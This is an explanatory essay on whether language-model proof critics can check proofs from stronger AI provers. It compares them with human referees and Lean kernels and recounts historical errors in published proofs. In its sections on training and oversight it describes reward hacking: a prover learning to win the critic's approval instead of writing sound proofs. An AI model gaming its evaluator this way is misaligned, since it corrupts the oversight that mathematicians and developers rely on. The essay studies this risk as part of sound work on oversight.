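# Can learned proof critics be trusted to oversee superhuman mathematical reasoning?

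## What is a learned proof critic, and why might one be needed?

A learned proof critic is a language model trained to judge mathematical proofs. It reads a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, reports the errors it finds and gives a verdict or a score. AI companies use critics to train other models to write proofs. Many mathematicians now also have an AI model check a draft before they post it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a mathematics blog post.

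Learned proof critics are in demand because too few people are available to check new proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts, all from one unreleased model. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, report that an average result took about three hours of computation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count results on 372 open problems in that release. Of these, 42% had a complete computer-checked proof, and the correctness of the other two hundred or more rested on prose. Ordinary papers are increasing too. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, reports that monthly mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. The number of qualified referees did not rise with them, and Craven expects editors to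 avoid anyone known for mass-producing AI papers, so the requests will fall on the same experts as before.

### Informal and formal proof

A proof is an argument that establishes a statement through logical steps. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined it precisely as a list of formal statements in which each entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries of the form A and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026) recalls this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and reports knowing of no mathematician who ever tried to submit a paper that kept strictly to it.

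Mathematicians publish informal proofs. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes these as a mixture of natural language and symbols that leaves many steps for a competent reader to fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a fixed formal language, so a program can check it.

A simple theorem, that the sum of two even integers is even, shows the difference. In the informal proof, we write the two even integers as m = 2j and n = 2k, where j and k are integers. Their sum is 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is also twice an integer and therefore even. Bates College's *Lesson Three* (2012) gives a slightly fuller version of this proof.

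Writing the same argument formally requires a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The most important one here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. The version below adapts an example from Lean's official textbook, with the letters changed to match the prose.

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_sum (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
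    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Line by line:

- The `def` line fixes what "even" means: a is even if there is some b with a = 2b. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- The `theorem` line introduces two numbers and two assumptions. The label `hm` names the assumption that m is even, and `hn` does the same for n.
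- `IsEven (m + n)` is the claim. Everything after `by` is the proof.
- The first `obtain` line unpacks the assumption about m into a number j and the fact, labelled `hj`, that m = 2j.
- The next line does the same for n. It has to produce a new number k, because nothing says that the two halves are equal.
- The last line offers j + k as the number whose double is m + n. To justify this it replaces m by 2j and n by 2k, then cites the rule that 2(j + k) = 2j + 2k, which Lean's library stores as `Nat.mul_add`.

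The prose proof used that last rule without stating it. It also relied on the reader to notice that j and k must be different letters because the two numbers may differ. A student who wrote j for both would have proved only that a number added to itself is even, and a tired reader might miss the error. The corresponding Lean proof would fail to compile.

Here the two versions are about the same length, but in research mathematics the formal one can be much longer. DeDeo and Duede compare the informal and Lean versions of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a problem about sets of numbers and their sums. The informal version has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations.

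### Three checkers

A human referee is normally an expert whom a journal editor has asked for an opinion. The referee reads the prose, following the main argument, filling gaps from experience, and looking harder where something seems doubtful. Craven calls the work generally thankless. A favourable report means that one or a few competent people found no serious error and thought the result worth publishing.

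A critic reads the same prose, and its output looks much like a referee's report, with a list of problems and a grade. But "correct" from a critic is best understood as a prediction that an expert marker would say "correct", because developers typically train the model to reproduce the marks that experts have given to proofs. The critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), for instance, learned to give scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The prediction may be very good, but the critic is likely to miss whatever the markers tended to overlook.

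The kernel of a proof assistant checks formal proofs, not prose. Lean first translates `obtain`, `rw` and the other commands in the example above into a single expression in a minimal logical language, and the kernel, a comparatively small program, checks whether that expression proves the stated theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own kernels, explains why the kernel's small size matters: the tools that search for a proof can be as complicated and buggy as one likes, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Programmers have written several independent kernels, and slides from Lean's developers point out that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

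When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. Lean's reference manual distinguishes this from whether the statement is the intended one. For example, Bates College states the theorem above for integers, but the kernel accepts a Lean version that covers only natural numbers and so leaves out every negative even number. Whether a formal statement means the same as the informal theorem is the problem of statement fidelity, and someone has to settle it by reading.

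Verifying a theorem with a kernel also doesn't show whether a particular prose proof of it is sound. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be one more than the product of all the numbers up to N. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, and M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. The faulty step is the inference that M is prime. When N = 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 times 11. Lean users have proved the theorem many times, but their formal proofs don't make that step valid.

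### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is a flawed proof that a checker passes as correct, and a false reject is a correct proof that it marks as wrong. OpenAI gave a public example of a false accept in February 2026, when it released attempts at the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely to be right, but that one it had earlier been confident in turned out to be wrong.

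A critic can accept a flawed proof or reject a sound one, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The critic in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, reads every proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reading catches a certain flaw half the time. Eight independent readings will all miss it only once in 256 cases. But if one reading also rejects a sound proof one time in twenty, at least one of the eight will reject it about one time in three. Both results assume that the readings err independently, and a flaw that the model never notices will get through eight readings as easily as one.

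Competent people can also disagree about what counts as a flaw in an informal proof. Take the faulty "therefore" about primes. DeDeo and Duede call the step incorrect, and as a general inference it is. But a defender could reply that the proof assumes N is the largest prime, so any composite number must have a prime factor no larger than N; M has none, so under that assumption M must be prime. On this reading, the author left out a sentence but made no mistake. A strict marker and a lenient one would grade the proof differently, and a critic trained on either's marks would learn that marker's standard. The kernel avoids the dispute because it accepts no omitted steps.

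### Why training needs a judge

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a problem. The model, here called the prover, writes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If r(x, y) is the reward for answering problem x with text y, training pushes the average of r as high as possible, so it favors sound reasoning only to the extent that r reflects it.

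The reward r is easy to build for problems with a short answer, because a program can compare the model's final number with the known one. According to Shao and colleagues, this does not work for proofs because a model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky errors, and many theorems have no final number to compare. In the even-number example, every attempt, good or bad, ends with "so m + n is even", so a check on the last line would reward them all equally. The reward has to depend on the whole argument. *ProofVerifier* (2026) makes the same point when explaining why proofs are harder to train on than calculations.

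That judge could be a person, but training needs far more verdicts than experts can supply. It could be a kernel, if the prover writes formal proofs. It could also be a critic, which would then serve as a reward model, a model whose score another model learns to increase. The prover may then learn to raise the score without writing better proofs, a problem called reward hacking.

Formal checking is becoming a more serious alternative to the critic. In March 2026, *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) described translating ordinary proofs into formal ones as too tedious to use systematically. By November, Clason and colleagues had written that AI agents built on openly available models could do it with relative ease. This AI translation, called autoformalisation, works best where libraries of formal mathematics already contain the background a proof needs. *Automatic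 Textbook Formalization* (2026) names missing textbook material as the first obstacle to using it routinely for research. A critic needs no such library, and it can also comment on the prose that people will read.

### "Superhuman" and "oversight"

Here, "superhuman" means that a prover's output exceeds what the available experts can readily check, even if the prover does not surpass every mathematician at everything. It may produce proofs too quickly, as with seven hundred manuscripts in a day. Its proofs may be too long. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) observes that recent formal proofs by AI agents exceed what any one person could read and check from end to end without substantial help. Or the ideas may be too deep for more than a few specialists to follow. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.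 Even for the more modest First Proof problems, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

A critic used for oversight needs more than a good average score on a test. Its verdicts must stay reliable when the prover is stronger than the critic, and when developers have trained the prover to get the critic's approval. Suppose a critic wrongly accepts only 5% of flawed proofs. If a prover produces fifty flawed proofs of a false theorem, and the critic's errors on them are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 92%. Someone who sees only the accepted proof can't tell that there were many rejected attempts. Training the prover on the critic's scores can make matters worse, because it may shift the prover's whole output towards the kind of proof that the critic misjudges.

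A kernel has an advantage here because it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, people need to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning. Even so, Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and recommends stricter checks for them than for a colleague's honest work.

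How much trust a critic deserves therefore depends on how its failures differ from those of referees and proof assistants, and in particular on whether a capable prover can find them. It also depends on the uses, if any, for which the critic's verdict can replace formal checking.

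## How do errors get past human referees?

A mathematics paper usually goes to one referee, who does not read every line, according to *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024). The study draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and on 100 referee reports on correctness. The interviewees said that refereeing a paper usually takes eight to ten hours, although some had spent fifty, and one remembered spending six weeks on nothing else. Editors seldom ask for a second report because it would double the work. The interviewees talked mostly about higher-ranked journals, and several thought that lower-ranked journals hardly referee papers at all. One disagreed, arguing that less sought-after referees have more time.

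### What a referee checks

Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" that a paper is accurate, and editors differ over what that takes. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, wrote to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Eleven of them answered a question about proofs: six wanted the referee to check every proof in detail, and five were content with some. On average, the editors guessed that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, with averages of 61.3% for top journals and 42.5% for middling ones. These are guesses from a handful of people, though editors do read the referees' reports. Someone who reads the published paper can't tell whether its referee checked correctness well.

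Experienced referees look for the place where a proof is most likely to fail. One told Greiffenhagen about opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because anyone who had tried the problem would know the difficulty had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, found it excellent, and believed the rest. According to one editor, older mathematicians tend to skip the proof of a lemma if they can see how they would prove it themselves. This is a sensible way to check whether the lemma is true, but it means they don't read the author's proof.

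Referees slow down when a theorem looks too strong for the methods behind it, when a small lemma clashes with what they know from other papers, or when the level of detail suddenly drops. Line Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarises, also suggest that referees compare a result with what they already know and check in detail mainly what surprises them. So a false lemma that every specialist expects to be true will get less attention than a true one that looks odd.

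The author's name also matters. Editors defended lighter checks for people with a good record, and one said the process would break down if every paper were checked as closely as a new PhD's. But referees look harder when an established author moves into an unfamiliar area. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience. 39% agreed that a trusted author often makes them very confident that a submitted proof is correct, and 41% disagreed. They also describe an experiment in which 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was. Those who were told that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous analyst, rated it 17 points higher out of 100. The argument fell short of a proof, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters used real proofs, perhaps because those proofs were easy.

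### Gaps

Referees rarely find an outright mistake that destroys a result. Much more often, they report a gap because they can't follow a step. Every informal proof has gaps, and Geist and colleagues describe two kinds distinguished by the philosopher Don Fallis. In an enthymematic gap, the author has worked through the missing steps and left them out for brevity. In an untraversed gap, which looks the same on the page, the author never checked directly that the conclusion follows.

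To find out which kind of gap it is, the referee can try to fill it or ask the author. Greiffenhagen retells the best-known case, the refereeing of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two of the referees spent a whole summer on their part of the manuscript and emailed Wiles questions every day. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Nick Katz, one of the two referees, had missed the flaw earlier while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles repaired the argument with Richard Taylor the following year. The referees caught this flaw, but few papers get this much attention from experts.

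Sometimes nobody establishes whether a paper is correct. One interviewee had spent weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they did not believe it but could not find a mistake. An editor could not get anyone even to give an opinion on another paper, then learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found the error. Editors also receive reports that are sketchy or cover only the first half of a paper. By then they have often held the paper for a long time, and one editor admitted to publishing "grudgingly" in most such cases.

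### How far mathematicians agree about a proof

Experiments with short proofs have found less agreement about correctness than the London Mathematical Society described in 2011, when it told the British Parliament that "there is no room for disagreement" about whether an argument is correct once experts have studied it.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) describes an experiment in which 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students read six purported proofs on a screen while a hidden camera tracked their eyes. They took as long as they liked to judge each proof valid or invalid. Four of the six concerned the same theorem, that if 3 divides n² then 3 divides n.

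| Purported proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divisibility by 3, clear mistakes | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Divisibility by 3, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Divisibility by 3, very brief | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Divisibility by 3, clear mistake | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x, by a limit | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, one false step | 0 | 8 |

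None of the mathematicians accepted any of the three proofs with clear mistakes. The sixth proof is a fair test because its logic holds apart from the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All twelve mathematicians rejected the proof, while eight students accepted it.

The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three proofs. Proof 3 goes straight from n·n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The step is correct, but it relies on an unstated standard fact, that a prime that divides a product divides one of the factors. The theorem is little more than a special case of that fact, so a stricter reader may feel that the proof assumes what it was meant to prove. More surprisingly, five of the twelve mathematicians rejected Proof 2, which earlier researchers had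 used as their example of a genuine proof. One of the five rejected it because the ingredients were there but in the wrong order.

That study sampled only twelve people from one university, but a larger one also found substantial disagreement. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians accepted it more readily than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Many would probably have done so if they had simply overlooked the problem, so the disagreement seems to be partly about how much a proof may leave out. Mathematicians also disagree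 about unusual kinds of proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study of nearly a hundred mathematicians in which 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one.

Referees in mathematics agree with each other more than referees in other fields do. Geist and colleagues compared how far referees of the same paper agree on whether to accept it, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference, with 76 papers, scored 0.78. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science, which also deals largely in theorems, ranged from 0.20 to 0.56, while two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13. High agreement doesn't show that referees catch errors, because they were judging whether a paper deserved acceptance, which includes its interest and novelty, and two referees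 who skip the same plausible lemma can still agree.

The eye-tracking records also show that the mathematicians moved between lines about 79 times per proof, against 53 for the students, and that most of the extra movement was back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the sixth proof they did this especially where the second line depended on an unstated reason. They appear to have been checking that each line followed from the one before. The records also cast some doubt on what mathematicians say about their own reading. One participant said that she normally scans a whole proof before going through it line by line, but her eye movements showed no such scan. Greiffenhagen's interviewees may also have described their habits imperfectly, although a ten-line proof gives readers no chance to jump to a later page, as they can in a long paper.

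### Three published errors

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, if regions that share a border must have different colours. The proof stood for eleven years. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he had to free one. He would start from one neighbour, say a red one, and swap red and yellow throughout the chain of red and yellow regions connected to it. The swap creates no conflict at any border, and if the chain does not reach a yellow neighbour, red becomes free for the missing region.

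With five neighbours one swap may not be enough, so Kempe made two. Suppose the neighbours, in order around the region, are red, blue, yellow, green and blue. If a chain of red and yellow regions joins the red neighbour to the yellow one, it separates the first blue neighbour from the green one. Kempe could then swap blue and green on one side of the chain, which turns that blue neighbour green. If a red–green chain joins the red neighbour to the green one, it separates the other blue neighbour from the yellow one, and a second swap turns that blue neighbour yellow. No neighbour is then blue, so the region can be. Each swap is sound alone, so a reader who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. But the two chains can cross, and then the first swap may recolour part of the second chain and break it. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, with a map on which the method fails.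 The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with the help of a computer in 1976.

The next error lasted longer. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem in homotopy theory, the study of shapes up to continuous deformation, stating that a certain kind of algebraic object, with strict rules for combining its parts, can describe every such shape. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that these objects cannot describe even the ordinary sphere, because the strict rules are too rigid to record some of its higher-dimensional structure. Simpson did not identify the faulty step in the original proof, so an outsider could not easily tell which paper was wrong. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, wrote in a 2014 essay on the origins of his work on computer-checked proofs that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded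 each other that it did not apply. He believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 22 years after publication. Other mathematicians had stopped using the result, he wrote, but nobody had challenged him or Kapranov on it.

The third case involves the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. The Busemann–Petty problem, posed in 1956, concerns two convex bodies that are symmetric about the same centre. If every slice through the centre of one is smaller than the matching slice of the other, must its volume be smaller too? In a paper published in the *Annals* in 1994, Gaoyong Zhang concluded that the answer is no in four dimensions. His argument relied on the claim that the four-dimensional cube is not an "intersection body", which is a body whose radius in each direction equals the volume of the slice of some other body perpendicular to that direction. A few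 years later, Alexander Koldobsky used a new method based on Fourier analysis to show that the cube is an intersection body. Zhang then proved that the answer in four dimensions is yes, and the *Annals* published that proof in 1999.

### How many errors are there?

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many published theorems have faulty proofs. In 1972 Philip Davis reported that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had said, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed (quoted in Greiffenhagen). In 1935 Maurice Lecat catalogued 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed thought serious mistakes are rare. Greiffenhagen sees some evidence for this in the fact that mathematicians tell stories about the ones they know, though people can only tell stories about errors that somebody has found.

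Corrections are easier to count, and Joseph Grcar published a survey of them in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2013. But the number of corrections is a poor guide to the number of errors. For a correction to appear, someone has to notice the mistake and report it, the author has to accept it, and the journal has to print a notice. If, to use invented numbers, readers notice a third of serious errors, authors concede half of those, and journals print notices for half of what authors concede, then one serious error in twelve leads to a correction. A journal with many corrections may simply have attentive readers. Some notices also correct trivial slips, which raises the count.

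Other researchers' papers revealed all three errors above, so searching for authors' correction notices would be a bad way to find them. Journals may also sometimes be reluctant to help. Stoimenow (2022) describes how journals reacted in specific cases when someone questioned the correctness of published mathematics, and blames complacency among academics.

### Does reuse catch what referees miss?

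Many mathematicians would reply that refereeing was never what made theorems reliable. The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave the classic version of this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They held that a proof is a message to other mathematicians. If the result is interesting, people explain it to colleagues, teach it, look for simpler proofs, generalise it and use it in their own work. A theorem that survives all this has passed many tests, and the referee's report was only an early and fairly weak one. They were arguing against formal proofs that programs work correctly. They said nobody would want to read or discuss such proofs, so the proofs would never go through the process that makes ordinary mathematics trustworthy.

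Greiffenhagen's editors largely agreed with the part about mathematics. They said that mistakes usually surface when someone tries to use a result or prove it another way, and that the author is most often the one who finds them. One editor, reading the printer's proofs of his own paper for *Inventiones Mathematicae*, another leading journal, found a serious error that the referee had missed and withdrew the paper. Many readers should also catch errors that a single referee misses. *The role of testimony in mathematics*, a 2020 article in the journal *Synthese*, argues that each further expert who checks a proof adds to its reliability, because experts with different backgrounds check it in different ways.

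The Busemann–Petty case fits this account well. A specialist with a new method reached a contradictory result within a few years, and the original author settled the matter. The Kapranov–Voevodsky case fits it less well. Doubt spread and people avoided the theorem, which protected the rest of the literature but also meant that they stopped testing it. For fifteen years nobody established publicly which paper was wrong, and a newcomer who read only the published article would have had no warning.

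Kempe's proof shows a more basic limit of reuse as a check. The four-colour theorem is true, so no false result could follow from it, and mathematicians could have used it for a century without learning that the proof had failed. Reuse tests a theorem mainly through its consequences, so it can expose a bad proof of a true statement only if someone rereads the argument, as Heawood did.

Mathematicians who use a published result may not often go back to check its proof. Weber and colleagues report a survey of 118 research mathematicians, of whom 72% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof is correct because an academic journal published it. For 83%, the same was true of proofs by an author they trust, and 74% said they sometimes read a published proof to understand it better without checking whether it is right. These habits are reasonable, since no one could re-derive everything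 they cite, but they mean that a paper cited a hundred times may have been checked far fewer times. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found an impossible result on a doctoral student's blackboard. The student had checked every computation but had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

The defence is therefore strongest for important results that many people study. Organisers of large prizes seem to agree. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, awards a prize only after the solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. For a paper that few people read, the referee may be the only person besides the author who ever examines the proof.

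### More papers for the same referees

Referees were short of time before AI systems began to write papers. Editors told Greiffenhagen (2023) that the refereeing system was "under stress" from too many papers and too few referees, and a few thought it was already collapsing. Top journals had adapted by first asking a senior mathematician for a quick opinion on whether a result is important, and sending the paper to a technical referee only if that opinion is favourable. Greiffenhagen attributes this practice to the growth in submissions and the labour of checking correctness. It saves referees' time, but nobody checks the correctness of a paper rejected as not important enough, and the author may then post it online or send it elsewhere.

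Craven counted 2,267 more mathematics preprints in August 2026 than in January. If journals sent each extra paper to one referee for eight to ten hours, they would need between 18,000 and 23,000 more hours of expert work every month, equivalent to well over a hundred people refereeing full time. Not every preprint goes to a journal, and some of the increase may be seasonal or unrelated to AI. But a paper that one journal rejects often goes to another, which needs its own referee.

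AI-written papers may also be harder to check per page, because they weaken the signals referees use to decide where to look. A model can write a doubtful step as fluently and in as much detail as a sound one, so a change in the writing is less likely to reveal it. The author's record is also less informative if the author did not devise the argument and perhaps cannot answer the kind of question that Katz put to Wiles. A referee who can't rely on these signals has to read more of the proof line by line, which takes longer than the eight to ten hours that editors now struggle to get.

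## What happens when a proof is too long for anyone to check?

The longer a proof is, the more chances its readers have to miss an error. Suppose a proof has n essential steps, each with a chance e of containing an undetected error. If the errors are independent, all n steps are sound with probability (1 − e)^n. The table uses e = 0.001, or one undetected error per thousand steps. That rate is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real one.

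| Essential steps | Expected errors | Chance that every step is sound | Chance of no fatal error, if 1 error in 20 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 95.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 77.9% |

According to the third column, a proof with 5,000 steps almost certainly contains a mistake. Even if it does, that is a poor guide to whether the theorem holds, because mathematicians can repair many mistakes, as Wiles and Taylor did in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The last column assumes that authors can repair nineteen errors in twenty, which lowers the chance of a fatal error in each step to 0.00005.

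A lemma may also be true even if the written argument for it is bad, because the author often has a second reason to believe it, such as a worked example or a neighbouring theorem that agrees with it. Errors tend to cluster in passages that the author found hard or wrote in a hurry, so more proofs have no errors at all than the formula predicts for the same average error rate.

Formal proofs of famous theorems support this more optimistic view. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the odd-order theorem about finite groups and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that people or AI systems have formalised. All of them turned out to be true. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the formal proof with the papers behind it, and found many differences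 but none that established a mathematical error in the papers. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a formal proof of that conjecture, based on a 2007 book. But these theorems are a biased sample, because people choose to formalise results that experts have already studied for years. A little-read paper of the same length may be much less reliable.

The third column is the right one to use in some situations. If the question is whether this particular text is a valid proof, a repairable error still counts against it. If the theorem is false, no repair exists. Some arguments also depend on estimates with almost no room to spare, so a slightly wrong constant can invalidate everything after it. The formula can even overestimate a proof's reliability, because it treats errors as random. Someone who tries many arguments for a false theorem and keeps the one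 that readers accept has selected an argument with an error in it.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998. They followed a strategy of László Fejes Tóth, who had reduced the problem from infinitely many balls to a finite but enormous question about how balls can cluster around a central one. He later suggested using computers. The proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three large computer programs. One listed the possible patterns of neighbouring balls as graphs, another proved the many inequalities that the argument needed, and the third used linear programming to rule out each pattern that might have given a denser packing.

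The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, led by Fejes Tóth's son Gábor. After about four years, he reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it, because they had not been able to check all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify it later either. The *Annals* printed a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere a year later.

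The referees' 99% is hard to interpret because they had no record of similar proofs from which to estimate a failure rate. It expressed how confident they felt after reading the parts that people can read. Unlike the referees in the previous section, who skip lines because they are short of time, these referees had years. But reading a program doesn't show that it ran correctly on every one of thousands of cases.

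In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), a progress report by Hales and several collaborators, also lists repairable errors in the published proof that the referees had missed. The team finished the formal proof in August 2014. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), a computer can check the main statement in about five hours. This statement reduces the conjecture to three large computations, which the team verified separately, using two proof assistants. The longest took around 5,000 hours of processor time.

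Flyspeck settled whether the conjecture is true, but it did not certify the 1998 text, because Hales had reworked the mathematics for the formalisers and divided up the space around the balls differently. Hales estimates that the formalisation took about twenty years of human work and came to some 500,000 lines. He reports that the AI formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, took eleven days and produced 13 million lines. Length alone is therefore becoming less of an obstacle to formal checking. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

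### The classification of finite simple groups

Twelve people had the whole proof of Kepler's conjecture in front of them, but probably nobody has ever read the entire original proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, the collection of symmetries of an object. Mathematicians can break every finite group down into simple groups, much as they factor whole numbers into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

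The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups runs to over 10,000 pages, in about 500 journal articles by more than a hundred authors, according to an article in the online magazine Plus. Daniel Gorenstein proposed a sixteen-step plan for the proof in 1972 and helped coordinate the people working on it, according to the mathematician Mark Ronan's page *The Classification*. Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors, wrote in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that they completed it "sometime during the summer of 1980". As far as he could reconstruct, Ronald Solomon supplied the last piece. At least a thousand pages had not yet been published.

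The proof divides the possible groups into cases, and one of the missing pieces was the case of the "quasithin" groups, which are small in a technical sense. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them but never finished or published it. Gorenstein believed that this case had been proved and announced the full classification in 1983. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually took on the quasithin groups themselves. The work took them seven years and filled two books, published in 2004, which total about 1,300 pages according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

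Aschbacher then wrote, as quoted in Plus, that to his knowledge the new theorem "closes the last gap in the original proof", and added "for the moment". He was right to be cautious, because in 2008 Solomon and Koichiro Harada dealt with another, much smaller case that the original proof had omitted because of a miscalculation about one of the sporadic groups.

The quasithin gap was a missing argument rather than a false step, so better refereeing of the individual papers would not have exposed it. Each referee checked whether one paper's theorem followed, and nobody had the job of checking that the 500 papers together covered every case. A critic that graded the papers one at a time could have passed every one of them correctly and still missed the gap. In a formal proof, the final theorem would not compile until somebody had supplied the missing case or explicitly assumed it.

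The theorem seems to have been right, since Aschbacher and Smith found no new group. The proof could be repaired, but the repair depended on two people with decades of experience in the subject. *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995) dates most of the original papers to between 1955 and 1983. Someone who joined at 25 in 1983 would be 68 now. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons began a new, more unified proof, partly so that others could learn it. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the online notes *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describe the project as still in progress, with an expected length of around 7,000 pages. Once the remaining experts are gone, mathematicians may have trouble repairing the proof of a theorem they can still cite.

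Formalisation could preserve the argument without them. The odd-order theorem, an important early part of the classification, has had a formal proof since 2012. A Lean project called FormaTheoria is now working towards the rest, according to the title of its paper, which is cited in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026).

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, had a related problem on a smaller scale, because others believed one of his proofs but did not check it. He and Dustin Clausen had been building a theory to let mathematicians use algebraic methods in analysis over the real numbers. It rested on one difficult theorem, which states that certain algebraic objects measuring how two kinds of space can fit together are all zero. Scholze's *Liquid tensor experiment*, published in December 2020, challenged users of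 proof assistants to formalise the theorem. He thought it might be his most important so far. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof, suspected nobody else had dared to look at its details, and still had small doubts.

Several groups around the world were studying the theory, but as far as Scholze knew, they had all stopped before reaching this proof. His reputation may have discouraged people from checking the proof. Johan Commelin, who led the formalisation, told Quanta Magazine (*Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof*, 2021) that he was afraid of spending two years on it only to hear that everyone already knew the result because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to say publicly that the formalisation mattered.

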